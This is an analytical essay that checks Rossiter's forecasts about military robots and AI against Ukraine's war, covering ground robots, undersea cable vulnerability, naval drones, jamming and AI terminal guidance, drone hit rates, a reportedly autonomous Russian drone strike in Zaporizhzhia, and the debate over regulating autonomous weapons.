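These cases do not meet the first condition that Rossiter and Layton suggest. The Lowy Institute notes that Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear trenches and buildings and to hold ground. Rivero writes that Ukraine aims to keep soldiers out of the most dangerous areas rather than replace them. The second condition is closer to being met, because Ukraine now has whole companies that fight with ground robots, and its engineers may have to dig wider and smoother trenches so the robots can drive through.

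Andriy Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, has argued that units using ground robots could need up to 30% fewer infantry at the front by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80% fewer. Rossiter's idea of hype covers the first forecast because it is near-term. If robots do replace most front-line infantry, his caution about a revolution will look much weaker.

### Undersea cables

Rossiter's main work on uncrewed vessels is *Cable Risk and Resilience in the Age of Uncrewed Undersea Vehicles*, published in the journal *Marine Policy* in January 2025. It examines how robot submarines could help people attack or protect the cables that carry most international internet traffic. The abstract doesn't include his conclusions, but Andrade Santos (2026) summarises much of the argument in *Undersea Warfare in the 21st Century*. Rossiter had already discussed some of the same issues in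 *Undersea cables in an age of geopolitical competition* (2023), an article for TRENDS Research & Advisory.

Attacking an undersea cable is easier than defending it, because the attacker needs to reach only one point on a line that may run for thousands of kilometres. A simple vehicle carrying explosives also takes less time to develop than one that can repair a cable. About fifty states now own uncrewed undersea vehicles, and some are cheap enough for armed groups. Hamas tried to attack Israeli offshore energy installations with an uncrewed vessel in 2021, and the Houthis used undersea drones against merchant ships in 2024.

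In the 2023 article, Rossiter warned that states with modest resources, or shadowy groups loosely linked to a state, could "soon" do massive damage to the cable network at little cost, and that nobody might be able to prove who was responsible. He acknowledged that an attacker may not need an undersea drone, since simple equipment may be enough and cables are also vulnerable where they come ashore.

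Accidents cause most of the damage to undersea cables. Fishing caused 50.3% of cable faults between 1986 and 2023, and ships' anchors caused another 22.1%, according to Govella's *Undersea Cables, Geoeconomics, and Security in the Indo-Pacific* (2025). She argues that the basic risks have not changed much, although governments now pay more attention to sabotage. She treats undersea drones as a potential danger, and Andrade Santos gives no example of one cutting a cable. The threat Rossiter describes is plausible, but so far it is mostly a forecast.

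The harm also depends on how many other cables a country has. Rich countries can usually send their data by another route, but damage to a cable in 2017 left Somalia almost entirely offline for three weeks.

Rossiter sees better detection and faster repair as ways to discourage attacks on undersea cables. A saboteur is more likely to be caught if undersea drones can patrol a cable, and cutting it achieves less if they can mend it quickly and cheaply. Remote-controlled vehicles with robotic arms already repair cables, though with limitations. In 2023 he also recommended sensors along cable routes, stronger protection for landing stations, and more spare cables on different routes. He suggested that threatened states could also lay mines that recognise enemy vessels by their sound.

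Most cable owners are private companies, and Rossiter noted that they had been reluctant to pay for more protection. Repair capacity is also limited. Govella counts only about 60 ships to lay and repair more than 600 active and planned cables, and many of the ships are old. More ships and spare cables would help after an accident as well as an attack, so they would be worth having even if Rossiter turns out to be wrong about undersea drones.

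### Ukraine's naval drones in the Black Sea

Ukraine has used uncrewed vessels on a much larger scale, and most of them travel on the surface. Its best-known models, the Magura and the Sea Baby, are small, fast boats that sit low in the water, which makes them hard to spot. An operator steers them using a camera and a satellite link, usually to ram a ship with a load of explosives.

Ukraine attacked the Russian fleet at Sevastopol with drone boats in October 2022. In February 2024, it used them to sink the missile ship *Ivanovets* and the landing ship *Caesar Kunikov*. Russia moved many of its warships east to Novorossiysk, farther from Ukraine's coast. Ukrainian missiles also contributed to this move, having sunk the fleet's flagship in April 2022 and later struck its headquarters.

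Rossiter has not analysed this campaign in any of the publications that Rabdan Academy lists. It fits his point that a country no longer needs an expensive navy to threaten an enemy at sea, because Ukraine had almost no large warships. But it provides little evidence about undersea cables, because warships can move away and shoot back, and a surface boat can use a satellite link that does not work deep underwater.

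Ukraine has also begun to use undersea drones. In December 2025, its security service said that one had badly damaged a Russian submarine in port at Novorossiysk. Russia denied that the submarine was damaged.

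## Jamming, autonomy and his view of autonomous weapons

A jammer broadcasts strong radio noise on the frequencies a remote-controlled drone or robot uses, which drowns out the operator's commands and the video from the machine's camera. Both armies have looked for ways around jamming, and one of the most effective is to let software do part of the pilot's work.

### From jamming to software

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers, officials and manufacturers for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. According to the report, Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres, so a drone loses contact with its pilot just before it hits. Larger jammers disrupt signals over much wider areas.

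The simplest response to jamming is to change frequencies, but this helps only until the enemy finds and jams the new ones too. The American company Skydio sent Ukraine drones that used fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming defeated them. Another American drone, the V-BAT, first relied on hopping between frequencies and on a stronger signal. Later in 2024 it passed a test against seven jammers, but by then it also carried software that could work out the drone's position without satellite navigation.

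A fibre-optic drone has no radio link to jam. It unwinds a very thin glass cable behind it, and the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact. But the spool adds weight, the cable can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range.

On-board software can take over varying amounts of the flying. One widely used Ukrainian system has a cruise mode, which holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. It also has terminal guidance, which steers the drone to the target once the pilot has locked on. In combat, the software can recognise targets from about a kilometre away on average. A drone that locks on from that distance no longer needs its pilot when it comes within range of a portable jammer.

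In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), a reporter watched the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law test such a drone. The pilot selected a moving car, waited for the drone to lock on and let go of the control stick. The drone then flew itself to the car.

Terminal guidance is of little use if jamming prevents the pilot from finding a target. It also aims at the whole vehicle and cannot reliably hit a weak spot in a tank's armour. Fog, darkness, decoys and camouflage can confuse the software, so developers have to keep retraining it on new images.

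Long-range drones must cross a belt of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border. Some navigate by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. One such drone, the Lyutyi, reportedly carried out up to 80% of Ukraine's successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. When CSIS did its interviews, the Lyutyi could fly parts of its route without an operator, but an operator usually steered the final approach. With an FPV drone that has terminal guidance, the operator flies it towards the target and the drone then steers the final approach itself.

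### What the hit rates imply

CSIS reports that drones hit their targets about 10% to 20% of the time when pilots steer them by hand, and 70% to 80% of the time when software takes over. If each drone has a probability *p* of hitting, an attacker needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average. For a 90% chance of at least one hit, the attacker needs enough drones, *n*, that (1 − *p*)ⁿ is at most 0.1.

| Who steers the last stretch | Hit rate | Average drones per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of a hit |
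|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 10–20% | 5–10 | 11–22 |
| Highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | 4–7 |
| Software | 70–80% | 1.25–1.4 | 2 |

The study's two summaries of the gain do not quite match. The first is that software makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, which is true if the pilot would have hit 20% of the time. For a pilot who hits 10%, the improvement is seven- or eightfold. The second is that units need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which implies a manual hit rate of 11% to 13%.

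A highly skilled pilot gains much less from software, at most about 2.7 times. Software therefore helps most by letting an ordinary soldier outperform an expert after half an hour to a day of training. If that holds up, pilot skill will matter less than Ukrainian experts have said.

These figures come from interviews, not a controlled test, and some of the interviewees sell the software. A "hit" means the drone came down within a reasonable distance of the aim point, so it may not have destroyed anything. The last column of the table also assumes that drones fail independently of one another. A jammer that stops one drone will probably stop the next as well, so the number of manually flown drones needed could be even higher.

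The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100 and an FPV drone costs a few hundred dollars, so the software is a bargain even if the true gain is half as large. Yet Ukraine adopted the technology slowly at first. In 2024 it began buying 10,000 drones with such software, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. By October 2026, dozens of Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's drone.

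### What Rossiter expected of AI

Rossiter's *AI-enabled remote warfare* is dated 2023 in print but first came out in 2021, so it is also a forecast from before the full-scale invasion. The abstract starts from the Western habit of striking precisely from a great distance. That advantage was shrinking because rivals had acquired their own precision weapons and found countermeasures. Many Western experts expected AI to restore it.

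Rossiter argued that AI enthusiasts often exaggerated what the technology would do in the near term, played down lasting technical problems and overlooked the new vulnerabilities created by relying on it. He thought that in the longer term AI might even favour methods that go against the Western approach, such as "mass over precision" or the widespread use of autonomous weapons.

Rossiter's caution about the near term was justified for at least three years, as Ukraine's small purchases in 2024 show. He was also right that mass would matter, but it has not replaced precision in Ukraine. Terminal guidance makes cheap drones more accurate, so armies can have both. His later article with Plichta, on cheap attack drones, fits this development better.

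His 2020 introduction on military robotics opened a special issue of the journal *Small Wars & Insurgencies*, which he then turned into a book. The publisher's description of the book, *Robotics, Autonomous Systems and Contemporary International Security* (Rossiter, 2021), contrasts the atomic bomb, a single invention that changed international security, with robotics, where several technologies are maturing together. AI-guided drones, for example, combine cheap airframes, cameras, small computers and image recognition. The description also predicts that unresolved ethical, legal and operational problems will become more complex as the technology matures.

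Other contributors wrote the chapters closest to those problems, including one on automated target selection and one on whether soldiers can trust autonomous weapons. In the notes to his introduction, Rossiter cites the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons and a news report about hacked American drones. Lushenko's (2021) *Review of the special issue ‘robotics autonomous systems and warfare’* credits the contributors with explaining why drones spread, questioning how effective they are and examining the moral implications of using them.

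### The book with Layton

Rossiter sets out his views most fully in *Warfare in the Robotics Age*, written with Layton. Tyler Hughes, a US Air Force officer who reviewed the book, writes that Rossiter and Layton avoid saying exactly how or when robots will change warfare. They expect the most change in the long run from AI that keeps learning and adapting, but they also consider it the hardest kind to use because it is unpredictable. A weapon that changes as it learns may behave differently in battle than it did in tests.

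In their opening chapter, Rossiter and Layton complain that researchers argue about the ethics and law of military robots but do little to study how to test them or organise armies around them. They note that most countries lack the specialists to operate modern weapons well, and suggest that it may take a serious military defeat to make armed forces adopt robots faster. They expect countries that cannot obtain advanced robots to invest in countermeasures, including electronic warfare. Jamming in Ukraine shows the value of such countermeasures, although both armies there also have plenty of drones.

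The two authors describe a pressure towards autonomy that is separate from jamming. As war speeds up, commanders may have little choice but to rely on intelligent machines to watch the enemy and start the response. The authors worry most about what this could do in a nuclear crisis. For example, groups of robots that hunt submarines could threaten the weapons a country counts on for retaliation.

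Hughes also reports concerns from the book that robots could spread to terrorist groups or set off an arms race, and that sending them in place of soldiers could weaken moral opposition to war and so make conflict more common.

None of this shows whether Rossiter favours a ban on autonomous weapons, limits on them or neither. He and Layton devote a chapter to ethical and legal issues, but Hughes mentions no recommendation from it, and the opening chapter contains none. Their remark in the opening chapter that "it only matters how we decide to use robotic systems" is weak evidence that they would prefer rules about use to a ban, because they make it while discussing whether robots are weapons of attack or defence. Rossiter's description of autonomous weapons as contrary to the Western way of war does not reveal his position either, because it concerns how Western armies prefer to fight.

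Hughes predicts, based on the book, that robots will replace some of the people needed in combat in the near to medium term, and that these robots will probably be small, autonomous, fairly expendable and able to swarm. He calls the book well balanced, and Lewis (2025), in *Book Review*, recommends it to policymakers and senior leaders.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. On 24 August, The New York Times reported that AI alone had guided the drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence from Ukrainian investigators and drone experts.

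The experts found that drones of this type had a camera but no antenna for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. It contained a small Nvidia computer that cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). The Russians had not encrypted the computer, so the experts could examine its stored terrain images and its code, which they said showed what kinds of target it had learned to recognise. They believe an operator sends the drone to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and the software then chooses what to hit there, such as propane tanks.

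The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but weaker evidence that the drone chose its own target, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. Whether it did depends on its code, and the newspaper relied on the Ukrainian experts for its account of the code. Its reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

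If the account is right, whether to call the drone an autonomous weapon depends on what counts as the target. A person selected the petrol station, and the software then apparently selected the tanks. The drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). So the software probably did not target the three people, who were killed by fragments when the drone missed.

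Ukraine says Russia has tested such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says the country is testing its own in Russian-occupied Crimea. Nobody had reported deaths from those attacks by late August.

These are still exceptions. Until this year, both armies used image recognition on a large scale only after an operator had chosen a target. The Fourth Law told NPR in October that people still select the targets for its drones. McAuliffe (2026) writes in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be fighting within a few years. President Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

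The two predictions in Hughes's review have come partly true. Robots have taken over some dangerous work from soldiers, mostly supply runs. Most of the war's drones are small and expendable, but few are autonomous. CSIS found only small experiments with swarming, in which drones communicate and adjust to one another. The drones over Zaporizhzhia sent no radio signals, so they were probably flying as a group without coordinating.

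### Do the predictions rule out indiscriminate killing?

Hughes thinks the two predictions "dispel any fears" of a future like a *Terminator* film, in which autonomous robots kill people indiscriminately. He draws this inference himself, and it does not follow. A robot can be small, cheap and used alongside soldiers and still be bad at telling soldiers from civilians. A cheap drone may even be worse at it, because it has a cheap camera and a small computer.

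Launching more drones adds to the problem. If the software wrongly attacked a civilian once in every hundred flights, an army that launched ten of these drones would probably harm nobody by mistake, but one that launched 10,000 should expect about 100 such attacks. This error rate is hypothetical, and nobody has published a real one for these weapons.

The predictions make it less likely that machines will turn against the people who built them, as they do in *Terminator*. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, makes a similar point when he compares his drones to calculators. But a drone could still kill the wrong person if it misreads an image.

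The deaths in Zaporizhzhia do not prove that autonomous drones are less discriminating than piloted ones. If investigators are right, somebody sent the drone to a petrol station in a city, and a pilot with the same orders might have killed the same people or more. But a pilot could have seen them on the video and called off the attack, which nobody could do with this drone because it had no antenna.

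### Full autonomy and the case for rules

Layton Mandle, a postdoctoral fellow at the US Army War College, shares Rossiter's suspicion of hype but expects more from autonomy. In *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems*, Mandle (2026) argues that drones are not revolutionary because they have not changed strategic outcomes, countermeasures are catching up with them and they still depend on people. He thinks full autonomy could change that, because swarms would react too quickly for human-controlled defences and would not need a radio link or a pilot for each drone.

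Much of Mandle's evidence dates from around the end of 2024, before the recent growth in casualties from drones. His first reason also conflicts with Plichta and Rossiter's view that cheap drones can sometimes have strategic effects. He is close to Rossiter and Layton on the need for people, as they link predictions of a revolution to the belief that robots will replace large numbers of troops.

An autonomous drone still has to see its target, so smoke, decoys and bad weather can defeat it, and a defender can shoot it down. Mandle himself expects enemies to try "data poisoning", or corrupting the examples the software learns from. Ukraine and Russia have also copied each other's drones quickly, so neither is likely to be the only one with swarms for long.

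Supporters of regulation worry about what happens when no person makes the final decision. According to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons that operate without human involvement, while some experts argue that such weapons are safer. McAuliffe fears that autonomy's advantages in battle will take priority over human judgements about proportionate force and the protection of civilians. CSIS considers full autonomy very risky because commanders cannot easily understand how the software reaches a decision.

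Mandle accepts that these concerns are justified. He points out that image recognition can be biased by race and gender, and that governments or armed groups could use it to hunt particular people. But he argues that malicious actors ignore international rules, so regulation would hold back only the countries that obey it. Pentagon policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Mandle thinks the United States may eventually drop such limits to deter enemies who have none.

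His reply is strongest against a rule that only one side follows. Russia gets Nvidia computers that the company does not sell there, which shows how easily a determined state can get around restrictions. But he overlooks how much an army can gain while keeping a person in charge of targets. The 70% to 80% hit rate comes largely from drones whose operators had already chosen the target. A country that required a person to choose every target could keep most of that improvement, but it would give up attacks where jamming prevents the operator from seeing a target, and swarms too large for people to supervise.

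Such a rule would be difficult to enforce. The same drone, camera and computer can carry out either kind of attack, and the difference may lie only in the software. Ukrainian experts could examine the Zaporizhzhia drones' code because Russia had left it unencrypted. Ukrainian companies already encrypt theirs to stop Russia from copying it, and the encryption would also stop an inspector from reading it.
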